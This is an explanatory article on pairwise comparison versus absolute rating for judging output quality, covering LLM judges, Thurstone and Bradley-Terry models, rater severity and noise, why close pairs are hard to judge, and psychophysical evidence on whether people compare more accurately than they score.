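# Pairwise comparison and absolute rating for judging the quality of outputs

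## Scoring one output and comparing two

A judge can assess the quality of an essay, a translation or a chatbot's answer in two ways. In *absolute rating*, the judge looks at one output and gives it a number or grade on a fixed scale, such as 7 out of 10. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge looks at two outputs and says which is better, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. Absolute rating is also called pointwise, cardinal or direct scoring, and pairwise comparison is also called relative, ordinal or comparative judgement. Teachers and psychologists have long used both. The choice between them now matters a good deal in artificial intelligence, where human judgement of model outputs is slow and expensive. Developers often give the job to a large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, and a model used this way is called an *LLM judge*.

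*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an instruction to the judge for each format, and one of its test cases shows the difference. Two chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan with a list of seven points. Five points overlap (greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining). Answer A adds dress and language, while answer B adds the conduct of meetings and indirect speech.

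For an absolute rating, the judge sees the question and one answer, writes a short explanation that weighs qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ends with a rating from 1 to 10. In an invented example, it gives answer A an 8 and, separately, answer B a 7. For a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both answers at once, weighs the same qualities, and ends with a verdict of A, B or tie. In a real comparison of these two answers, the LLM judge, GPT-4, preferred A when A came first and B when B came first, which suggests that the answers are close in quality.

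Two scores can always be turned into a comparison. If A gets an 8 and B gets a 7, A wins, and if both get a 7, they tie. But a comparison doesn't show how good either output is, because "A is better" is true of a brilliant answer beside a good one and of a poor answer beside a terrible one. Scoring also takes fewer judgments when there are many outputs. Ten outputs need ten ratings, while comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparative verdicts when someone changes the judge model.

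### A short history

Cambridge University ranked its students before it gave them marks. For much of the eighteenth century, a team of examiners read through the students' papers and published an order of merit the same night. Numerical marks for individual answers date from 1792 and are usually credited to William Farish, who ran the examinations that year, although the evidence for his role is thin. Examiners can add marks up, and marks also show how far apart students are. In one year around 1863, the best mathematics student at Cambridge scored 7,634 out of a possible 17,000 and the runner-up scored 4,123, a much larger gap than "first" and "second" suggest.

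Comparison returned through psychology in 1927, when Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* described how to build a measuring scale solely from judgments of "better" and "worse". Judges could compare weights, shades of grey, children's drawings or samples of handwriting. The more consistently they preferred one sample to another, the farther apart the two were placed on the scale. British exam boards later used this kind of comparison to check that their A grades represented the same standard, with judges reading pairs of scripts from different boards.

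Developers of language models use both formats, sometimes in the same project. In their work on summarising text, OpenAI's researchers had people compare pairs of summaries and used the verdicts to train a *reward model*, which gives any summary a number predicting how much people would like it. They then trained a summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. To find out which of their summarising models was best, they used absolute rating. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) later reanalysed data from this project in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*.

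Zheng and colleagues applied both formats to LLM judges in 2023. The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. Researchers still use both formats. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) lists scores, rankings, labels and pairwise preferences among the outputs researchers now ask LLM judges for.

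### Latent quality and three kinds of error

To call a score wrong, we need some idea of what it should have been. Models of judgement supply this by assigning each output a *latent quality*, an unseen number that the judge's scores or verdicts reflect imperfectly. Thurstone argued for a similar idea because the same observer, shown the same two specimens on different days, does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone concluded that the excellence the observer perceives must fluctuate, and placed each specimen on the scale at the value it evokes most often. Thurstone acknowledged that the scale is an artificial construct, and we can use it without believing that an essay contains a quantity of goodness.

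With latent quality in hand, a simple way to write down a score is

score = latent quality − severity + drift + noise

where severity is the judge's fixed harshness, drift is any change in the judge's standards as the session goes on, and noise is whatever random error remains.

A severe judge gives low scores whatever the quality of the work, and a lenient one gives high scores. This is a *bias*, an error in the same direction every time. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, estimate it with the many-facet Rasch model, in which a stricter rater lowers the odds of each step up the scale by the same factor for every output. LLM judges can differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese-language student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points.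 On a set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in severity by about 1% of the score range, while the spread among the models was 15 to 33%.

Studies have found drift in some settings but not others. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed a group of people marking an exam essay over five successive periods and found that their severity moved towards the average. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, looked for drift in three years of geography and psychology papers in England and found no sign that markers changed during any exam series. Most statistical models of raters treat severity as constant. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) relaxes this assumption because raters may change as they go and a rating may depend on what the rater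 has just read. An LLM judge that scores each output in a fresh conversation cannot drift through fatigue or growing leniency, but its severity can change when its provider replaces it with a newer version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity shifted in all five, in one case by 133 points out of 1000.

*Noise* varies from one judgement to the next and doesn't consistently push scores up or down. The same judge might give an answer a 6 one day and a 7 the next. Averaging reduces noise, and if the errors are independent, the mean of four scores has half the typical noise of a single score. But averaging doesn't correct for a judge's severity. When Sunkavalli had each model score every essay at least three times, the averages were more stable but not more accurate.

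The distinction matters because the three errors affect the two formats to different degrees. In an example that ignores noise for now, three answers have latent qualities of 8, 6 and 5, a harsh judge always takes off two points, and a lenient judge always adds one.

| Answer | Latent quality | Harsh judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The judges' scores differ by three points on every answer. With a pass mark of 6, the harsh judge passes one answer and the lenient judge passes all three. But they both prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, because a judge's severity raises or lowers both sides of a comparison by the same amount.

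If the harsh judge becomes four points more lenient between reading A and reading C, C gets a 7 while A keeps its 6, and their order is reversed. Had the judge read the two answers side by side, the lenient mood would have raised the judge's opinion of both. Thurstone described a judge in a generous mood who sees more excellence than usual in both of two handwriting samples. A very fine specimen can also have the opposite effect and make the one beside it look worse, though Thurstone thought this effect slight for material as complex as handwriting.

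Pairwise comparison does not remove noise in the same way. The judge can misread either answer in a pair as easily as an answer on its own, and an error of a point or two is enough to reverse the order of B and C.

A judge's severity cancels out in a comparison only if the judge is equally severe with both outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated the severity of OpenAI's 15 raters separately for each summarising system and found that the same rater's severity varied from system to system, although some of the estimates rest on few ratings. A rater who is harder on one system's style than on another's will carry that difference into a comparison of the two.

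### Measuring how good a judge is

Researchers can't observe latent quality directly, so they test a judge against a *reference label*, a score or verdict they treat as correct. The English exam boards in the study by Baird and colleagues tested their own markers this way. A chief examiner marked a set of answers in advance, and the boards mixed those answers into the markers' ordinary work without telling them. A judge's *accuracy* is how often, or how closely, it matches the reference labels.

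The reference labels for LLM judges usually come from people, and a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on who those people are. Cong and colleagues compared the latent qualities estimated from seven mid-sized language models' scores of 1,600 news summaries with those estimated from human scores. The correlation was 0.41 when the human panel consisted of three experts and five crowd workers, and 0.69 when it consisted of the experts alone, although the models and their scores were the same in both cases.

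*Agreement* between judges is calculated the same way, except that neither side counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues define it as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The figure depends heavily on how ties are treated. In their data, human experts judging first replies agreed with one another 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. Random guessing would give 33% and 50% respectively, so the two figures should never be presented together without labels.

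*Stability* is how consistently a single judge repeats its judgments when it sees the same material again. It does not guarantee accuracy, since a judge that gives everything a 7 is perfectly stable but useless. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues therefore treat a judge's consistency with itself and its alignment with people as separate properties. With Sunkavalli's essays, one or two scorings per essay were enough for a model to reach 0.80 on an index of repeatability that runs from 0 to 1, but on three of the four English essay sets the models matched a human rater's scores less closely than a second trained human did.

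*Cohen's kappa*, a common statistic in this literature, corrects agreement for chance. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest value that difference could have had. Two judges who agree on 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. For scores, a weighted version penalises a three-point disagreement more than a one-point disagreement. The correction can be large. Two raters of OpenAI's summaries gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but the weighted kappa was only 0.50. Most raters gave 7s most of the time, so they would often agree whether or not they had read carefully.

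*Rank correlation* measures how closely two judges agree on the order of a set of outputs, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Kendall's version compares the outputs in pairs. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs the judges order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. If one judge ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C, they agree on five of the six pairs, so Kendall's correlation is 4/6, or 0.67, and Spearman's is 0.8.

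Correlations of any kind do not measure severity. The harsh judge and the lenient judge in the table have a rank correlation of exactly 1, yet their scores differ on every answer. Sunkavalli's 12 models all correlated similarly with the human essay scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, and a school could not have learned from those figures that its choice of model could move a student's mark by 219 points.

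## Why pairs with a small score gap are hard to judge

The *score gap* between two outputs is the difference in their latent quality. Pairs with a small gap are *close pairs*, and those with a large gap are *far pairs*. Judges make more mistakes on close pairs, whether they compare the outputs or score them separately. Much of this follows from arithmetic rather than a weakness in the judge.

### How often the better output wins

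In Thurstone's model, a judge's impression of an output fluctuates around its latent quality, and the judge prefers whichever output makes the better impression at that moment. So output A beats output B whenever

impression of A − impression of B > 0

On average, this difference equals the score gap. On any one occasion, noise in the two impressions pushes it up or down. If the impressions have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the difference is

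s² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2 × covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two impressions rise and fall together. Thurstone spaced the scale so that impressions of an output follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that the better output wins is then

P(better output wins) = Φ(gap / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its middle. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

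The three answers in the earlier example, A, B and C, have latent qualities of 8, 6 and 5. If each impression has a standard deviation of one point and the impressions vary independently, the covariance is zero and s is √2, or about 1.41. Answer A, which is three points better than C, then beats it 98% of the time. Answer B, which is one point better than C, beats it 76% of the time. If C improved from 5 to 5.8, B would still be the better answer, but it would win only 56% of the time.

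The covariance term accounts for the generous mood described earlier, which cancels part of the noise. If the correlation between the impressions is 0.5, s falls to 1 and B beats C 84% of the time. Contrast between a fine specimen and its neighbour adds to the noise, so with a correlation of −0.5, B wins only 72% of the time. Thurstone expected contrast to fade as two specimens get closer in quality, and set the correlation to zero in the simpler versions of the model.

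How often judges pick the better of two outputs depends only on the ratio of the score gap to the noise in their impressions. Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, has an example with three specimens, each 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. If the noise in A is 1 unit, it is 1.5 units in B and 2.25 in C. B is 1 unit above A, and C is 1.5 units above B. Judges pick the better specimen 71% of the time in both pairs, even though the second gap is 50% larger. A gap that is easy to see between two short factual answers may therefore be hard to see between two poems, if people's impressions of poems vary more.

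Verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish a small quality gap from a large amount of noise. This problem arises in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on training language models from preferences, whose model lets the noise differ from prompt to prompt. Doubling both the quality differences and the noise leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so telling the two apart requires further information.

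### The Bradley-Terry version

Most work on language models uses a close relative of Thurstone's formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It replaces the bell curve with the logistic curve and fixes the amount of noise, so that

P(better output wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

| Gap | Better output wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
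| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

The Bradley-Terry gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the better output wins. A gap of 1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 × s in Thurstone's model, and neither gap is measured in rating-scale points. The two models' curves are so similar that the choice between them rarely matters in practice.

The table also shows how much we can learn about a judge from a single surprising verdict. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) describes close pairs as near coin flips under this model. At a gap of 0.1, a verdict for the worse output is almost as likely as a verdict for the better one, so it is very weak evidence against the judge. At a gap of 3, a judge who follows the model should get only one verdict in 20 wrong, so several wrong verdicts in a row would suggest a systematic fault.

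### What a close pair costs in votes

If one verdict on a close pair is nearly worthless, we can collect more of them. Suppose n judges vote independently on the same pair, and a share p of them choose the better output. The usual 95% interval around that share is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

We can say with any confidence that one output is better only if the whole interval for its share of the votes lies above one half. At a gap of 0.1, the expected share is 52.5%, so the margin of error has to be smaller than 2.5 percentage points, which takes about 1,500 votes. At a gap of 0.5 it takes about 60 votes, and at a gap of 1 it takes about 14.

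The number of votes needed to tell which output is better rises steeply as the score gap shrinks. Near zero, halving the gap halves the better output's lead over 50%, so the margin of error must be halved too. That takes four times as many votes, because the margin of error falls only with the square root of the number of votes. For small gaps, the number needed is roughly 15 divided by the square of the gap.

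These figures are optimistic because they assume that the observed share exactly matches the expected one, and in about half of all samples it will fall short. For an 80% chance of a clear result, the number of votes must roughly double, to about 3,100 at a gap of 0.1. The formula is also unreliable for pairs with a large score gap, where it gives answers like three votes. Even five unanimous votes are not enough, since five coin flips all land the same way one time in 16.

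Thurstone, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, wrote that the law applies ideally to a single observer who judges every possible pair several hundred times. By the calculation above, several hundred votes per pair would be enough to detect gaps down to about 0.2, which takes about 380 votes, but not a gap of 0.1. Few projects that evaluate language models collect anywhere near that many votes on one pair of answers.

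As with averaged scores, extra votes reduce noise but not bias. If an LLM judge is biased toward longer answers, asking it 1,500 times gives a very precise estimate of how often it picks the longer one, but the bias remains.

### A small gap hurts scores too

It is tempting to think that close pairs are a problem for comparisons, and that scoring each output separately avoids it. But the comparison that two scores imply obeys the same law. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, set out the algebra as part of a method for training a language model by having it compete against others. If each score is the latent quality plus independent noise with standard deviation σ(score), the difference between two scores has a variance of 2σ(score)². The scores therefore put two outputs in the right order with probability

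Φ(gap / (√2 × σ(score)))

while a direct comparison gets the order right with probability

Φ(gap / σ(comparison))

In both formulas, accuracy falls towards 50% as the gap shrinks. Comparison is more accurate than scoring if σ(comparison) is less than 1.41 times σ(score), and less accurate if it is greater. The formulas don't determine which is true of a particular judge.

If each score has one point of noise, scoring answers B and C from the example separately puts them in the right order 76% of the time, the same as in the comparison above. Averaging four independent scores for each answer raises this to 92%. But real scores are usually whole numbers, so answers worth 6.2 and 5.9 may tie at 6.

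Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much the gap matters when replies are scored separately. GPT-5 scored each of several replies to the same prompt from 0 to 100. When two scores differed, their order matched that of the reference scores 67.6% of the time if the replies came from models of similar quality, and 98.2% of the time if one of the replies was deliberately bad.

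*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges in both formats. On a 10-point scale, the average difference between the two responses' scores was only 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When the judges had to name a winner repeatedly, they often changed their verdict on questions where the scores were almost equal. The paper calls this a paradox, because the judges picked winners without giving clearly different scores. Thurstone's model predicts this, since a judge who has to choose between two nearly equal impressions may choose differently the next time.

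### Noise, competing merits and unreliable labels

So far we have considered only noise that is large relative to the score gap. Close pairs can also be hard to judge because the two outputs are good in different ways, or because the labels researchers use to grade the judge's answers are wrong. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't settle how to weigh one merit against another, and more votes from the judge don't correct a wrong label.

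We can see noise most clearly by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Differences in taste between people can't explain these changes, because each participant's answers were compared only with their own earlier ones. With so few comparisons, though, the 15-point difference could easily be chance.

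Judges can also disagree because the two answers have different merits. In the earlier example about business etiquette in Japan, one answer added advice on dress and language, while the other covered meetings and indirect speech. A tourist might reasonably prefer the first and a negotiator the second, without either having misread anything.

Two answers can differ a lot in individual qualities but have a small overall gap, whose direction depends on how those qualities are weighted. Suppose answer A deserves a 9 for accuracy and a 5 for clarity, while answer B deserves a 6 and an 8. If both qualities count equally, the answers tie at 7. If accuracy gets 60% of the weight, A wins 7.4 to 6.8, and if clarity gets 60%, B wins 7.2 to 6.6.

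Suppose 60 of 100 judges put more weight on accuracy, 40 put more on clarity, and none makes errors. They will vote 60 to 40 for A every time. A Bradley-Terry model would treat this as a gap of 0.4 with a lot of noise, although every judge is certain. Asking the same judges again would distinguish stable disagreement from noise, because noisy judges would sometimes change their votes. Thurstone recognized this problem when extending his model from one observer to a group, writing that it was safe to assume a normal distribution unless the group was split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen".

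Some evidence suggests that people weigh more varied considerations when a pair is close. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!*, a study of image quality, grouped 192 pairs of images by the size of the quality difference. Decisions about small differences took longer and rested on a wider variety of attributes than decisions about large ones. However, the study calculated the size of each difference from how people's choices divided, so two very different images that split opinion evenly would count as a close pair. Competing merits may therefore have helped create the small gaps.

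Unreliable labels make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose a judge picks the better output in 60% of close pairs, the reference label is also right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs. They are both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and they agree on these too because there are only two options. The judge therefore matches the label on 52% of pairs, when guessing would match it on 50%.

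| Judge is right | Agreement with labels that are 60% right | Agreement with labels that are 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 52% | 59% |
| 90% of the time | 58% | 86% |
| 100% of the time | 60% | 95% |

Even a perfect judge reaches only 60% with the poor labels. An excellent judge and a mediocre one are 27 points apart with the good labels but hard to distinguish with the poor ones.

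Labellers find close pairs hard for the same reasons other judges do, so a judge's agreement with their labels falls faster than its accuracy as the gap shrinks. At a Bradley-Terry gap of 3, two independent judges who follow the model are each right 95% of the time and agree on 91% of pairs. At a gap of 1, each is right 73% of the time and they agree on only 61% of pairs. If the judge and the labeller share a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, they can agree much more often than these figures suggest without either being more accurate.

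### Whether a close pair has a right answer

Low agreement on close pairs might mean that judges fail to see which output is better, or that neither output is better. One way to distinguish these explanations is to use pairs where the better output can be identified without relying on opinion.

Wijaya, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to compare molecules by solubility, inhibition of an enzyme, and activity at the dopamine D2 receptor, all of which laboratories had already measured. The model's accuracy was near chance when the two measured values were similar and rose to about 65–66% for the largest differences. Laboratory measurements contain errors, but one molecule really is more soluble than another, so the lack of a right answer can't fully explain the poor results on close pairs.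 The modest accuracy on pairs with large differences suggests that the model also lacked some of the relevant chemical knowledge.

Two mathematical solutions can match line for line until one of them drops a minus sign. If only correctness counts, the score gap between them is as large as possible, but a reader may still find them hard to tell apart.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges on pairs of solutions where exactly one was correct. The judges could answer that both were correct, that neither was, or that a particular one was. When a much stronger model had written the correct solution, the judges did well, and one sometimes approached 100% accuracy. When the weaker model had written it, their accuracy was often below 20%. Noise would not make accuracy depend on which model was right. Stephan and colleagues conclude that the judges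 favour stronger models even when those models are wrong, and suspect that the better models' more convincing style misleads them. The weaker model can still give the better answer, so the gap between two models is not a reliable measure of the gap between two particular answers.

When quality is a matter of preference, a pair has a right answer only once we have said whose preference counts. We could define the better of two jokes as the one that most adults in Canada would choose. If 52.5% would choose the first joke, then it is the right answer, but finding that out would take about 1,500 votes. The other 47.5% would still disagree, and a developer choosing a joke for one particular user would learn almost nothing from the result. For most purposes, calling that pair a tie would be more useful.

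Judges who are allowed to call ties do so more often when the two outputs are closer in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested language models on pairs of search passages with different grades of relevance, and found more ties between the best and the merely acceptable passages than between the best and the unacceptable ones. When the models named a winner, even the weakest model was right more than 85% of the time. But every pair had a better passage according to its grades, so the models were calling ties where they had missed a difference. A tie verdict alone therefore doesn't show whether two outputs are equally good or the judge just can't tell which is better.

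### Accuracy and agreement by gap

Developers were already reporting results by gap size in 2023. For *Llama 2*, a family of language models from Meta, annotators chose the better of two responses and rated how much better it was. Meta trained one reward model to predict these choices for helpfulness and another for safety. A reward model is accurate on a pair when it gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose.

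| Annotator's preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Each model was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. The safety model drops by 39 points from the top row to the bottom, but part of that drop comes from the human labels. Annotators agreed with one another less on similar responses, and in the bottom row they said they were unsure of their own labels, so even a perfect predictor of quality would have lost points there.

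Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped votes by the two chatbots that wrote the answers. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for chatbots with similar win rates to nearly 100% for chatbots with very different ones. These percentages exclude tied votes, and so probably many of the closest pairs. The researchers also measured the gap between chatbots rather than between answers. A weak chatbot sometimes gives a better answer than a strong one, and that pair still counts as having a large gap.

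Landesberg's data has a reference score for every reply, so each pair has its own score gap. When GPT-5 compared two replies directly, its accuracy rose steadily from 66.3% for pairs with small gaps to 94.1% for pairs with large ones. The reference scores measure quality imperfectly, so the 66.3% probably understates how often GPT-5 chose the better reply.

A judge's own scores can also indicate which pairs are close before anyone collects human labels. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. An automated judge scored each attempt, and people compared attempts in pairs. The judge's scores agreed with people's preferences in 72.4% of the 2,990 comparisons where people had a clear preference. When the score gap was less than two points, agreement was 46.7% across 306 comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from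 chance. Agreement was 58.2% for gaps of two to five points, which implies about 80% for larger gaps. Someone using this judge could reasonably ignore any lead of less than two points, or send those pairs to a person.

The percentages aren't comparable across studies because "small gap" means something different in each. Brocai and Becker suggest that annotators could rate how close a pair is, or that researchers could use disagreement among annotators as a sign of closeness. But people may not be able to judge closeness reliably, and Brocai and Becker knew of no systematic study of how well disagreement predicts the size of the gap.

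### A case where accuracy did not keep rising

Zhao and colleagues found a less regular pattern. Two experts rated 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and a third reviewed the ratings and resolved the differences. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, then judged pairs of these pieces three times each. The last column below shows the accuracy we would expect from Thurstone's formula at each score gap if the noise stayed at the level estimated from pairs one point apart.

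| Gap in expert rating | Pairs | Observed accuracy | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1% | 55% |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4% | 65% |
| 4 | 53 | 56.2% | 69% |

The first three rows fit Thurstone's model well, but the fourth does not, since a judge should find it easiest to tell a 5 from a 1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge is best at telling outputs apart when their scores differ by about two points, but Thurstone's model would not produce such a peak, and there are simpler explanations.

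One possible explanation is chance. The last row has only 53 pairs, and three verdicts from one model on the same pair are probably not independent. If the model nearly always gives the same verdict each time, the 95% interval is about 43% to 70%, which just includes the expected figure. If the three verdicts were fully independent, the interval would be about 48% to 64%, and chance would be a poor explanation.

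Errors in the labels may also contribute. Only a 5 and a 1 are four points apart, and extreme ratings are more likely than others to be partly due to error, so the true gap between these pieces will tend to be smaller than four. This would flatten the curve, although it shouldn't normally make pairs four points apart harder to judge than pairs three points apart.

The remaining possibility is that the model and the experts used different criteria. When Qwen3-14B scored the pieces one at a time, the experts' ratings explained only 0.3% of the variation in its scores. If the model gave more weight to polish and the experts to originality, for example, a larger gap in the experts' ratings would not reliably mean a larger gap by the model's standards, and its accuracy could rise or fall from one row to the next. Extra votes from the same model would not fix that. The experiment doesn't show which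 explanation is correct, but more pairs with a gap of four would at least test whether the drop is real.

Zhao and colleagues also used this experiment to estimate that ranking by scores is 4.5 times as noisy as direct comparison. The estimate is fragile because they converted the noise to the experts' units by dividing it by the slope that links the model's scores to the experts' ratings, which was only 0.028. If the slope had been 0.014, a tiny change on a five-point scale, the ratio would have been 9. The data do show that this model's scores carried almost no information about what the experts valued, and that its comparisons carried a little.

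## Whether people compare more accurately than they score

The usual argument for comparison is that people have no stable inner scale of quality, so they improvise one whenever someone asks them for a score. Choosing between two outputs seen together doesn't require a scale, so a comparison should contain less error than the difference between two separate scores.

Each step of this argument could be wrong. People might have a better inner scale than assumed, comparing might introduce its own errors, and the benefit might be too small to matter. The evidence for the first step is old and fairly strong, but the evidence for the conclusion varies a lot by task.

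### Whether people have an inner scale

Psychologists have studied this with a task called *absolute identification*. A participant hears one of ten tones that differ only in pitch and has to identify it by number, from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest. The experimenter then gives the right answer and plays another tone. People are surprisingly bad at this, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005).

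The experiments measure performance in bits. Identifying two equally likely tones without error takes one bit, four tones two bits, and eight tones three bits. People reach a limit of 1.6 to 2.3 bits for pitch, and the higher figure is equivalent to only about five tones. The limit is 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution, 2.4 to 3.0 for the length of a line, and as high as 4.5 in one study of angles. Using all ten points of a rating scale without error would take 3.3 bits.

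Poor hearing doesn't explain the limit. Participants can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when the set contains only those two, yet they confuse them when the set is larger. Spacing the tones farther apart also barely helps. In Stewart and colleagues' own experiment, participants managed 1.26 bits whether there were six, eight or ten tones, and doubling the spacing raised this only to between 1.4 and 1.5 bits.

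People's answers also lean towards the previous tone and away from tones heard earlier. When the same tone came up twice in a row, participants in the ten-tone version identified it correctly more than 98% of the time. Stewart and colleagues concluded that people do this task without a stored scale. In their *relative judgment model*, a listener estimates the difference between the new tone and the last one, then adds it to the last tone's correct number. If the last tone was a 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the listener answers 6. The same researchers also report strong sequence effects in a sorting task (*Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*).

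Other psychologists accept the results but dispute the explanation. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, objected that the model predicts people's answers well but not their response times. They also found that people became more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, which the model could reproduce only by getting other results wrong. Stewart, in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied that the model does predict this improvement if its parameters are estimated from individual trials, although it underestimates its size.

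*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent) tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers showed 16 students a series of lines of eight different lengths and asked how many sizes each line was from the one before. If people identify lines by judging these jumps, they should be good at judging them. The students were right only 35% of the time even when the line hadn't changed, and did no better than chance on the larger jumps. Guest and colleagues think people compare each line with memories of the whole set, which would amount to a sort of inner scale. They acknowledge that people might judge jumps well without being able to report them, and that the feedback students received gave the size of the jump rather than the line's place in the set.

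The argument for comparison doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it only requires that people's inner scale be crude or unsteady. Both sides agree that people identify single items far less accurately than they tell two items apart. It is less clear how far results about tones apply to essays or chatbot answers. Essays differ in many ways at once, so a marker has more information to use than a listener judging pitch alone. A marker may also have written grade descriptions and sample essays to refer to, whereas the participants in these experiments had only their memories.

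### What a comparison saves

In another of Guest and colleagues' experiments, 21 students identified lines from memory and also did a matching task that displayed all eight lengths around the target. They were more accurate when they could see the alternatives, though still far from perfect.

But people can't see two long texts at once, as they can two lines. Someone comparing two essays has to remember the first while judging the second, so the comparison also relies on memory. The advantage of comparing should therefore shrink as the outputs get longer.

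We can work out what comparing saves by splitting the error in a score into two parts. The judge forms an impression of the output, which contains some noise, and then translates it into a number, which adds more. Comparing two outputs skips the translation but adds some noise of its own, because the judge has to weigh one impression against the other. If all these errors are independent,

variance of a score difference = 2 × (impression noise² + translation noise²)

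variance of a comparison = 2 × impression noise² + weighing noise²

Suppose the impression noise and the translation noise are each 1 point, and the weighing noise is half a point. For two outputs one point apart, sorting the scores picks the better one 69% of the time, and a direct comparison picks it 75% of the time. If training and clear grade descriptions cut the translation noise to 0.3 points, sorting the scores is also right 75% of the time, and comparing has no advantage.

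Even judges with a good internal sense of quality can do better by comparing outputs if they are bad at turning that sense into scores. Judges who are used to the rating scale may gain almost nothing from comparing.

### The objection that scores can always be sorted

Comparisons can't be better than scores, according to one argument, because anyone with two scores can sort them to get a comparison. By the *data processing inequality*, a result in information theory, processing data never adds information about its source. Sorting is a kind of processing, so the comparison can't contain more information than the scores.

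This is correct when a team has already collected scores, because turning them into verdicts won't make them more accurate. But the argument covers direct comparisons only if people compare by scoring each output in their heads and picking the higher number. If they compare some other way, the verdict isn't derived from scores, and the inequality doesn't apply. For example, someone can find out which of two children is taller by standing them back to back, without guessing either height in centimetres.

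In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people compare items by scoring each one first. If they do, the researchers reasoned, direct comparisons should contain about as many errors as sorted scores. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to choose the larger or better item in each pair. The researchers then sorted the scorers' answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error.

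| Task | Error when comparing | Error when sorting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Comparing produced less error than scoring in all seven tasks. However, the last two tasks have no right answers, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed with one another, and we can't conclude that the comparers were more accurate on those two.

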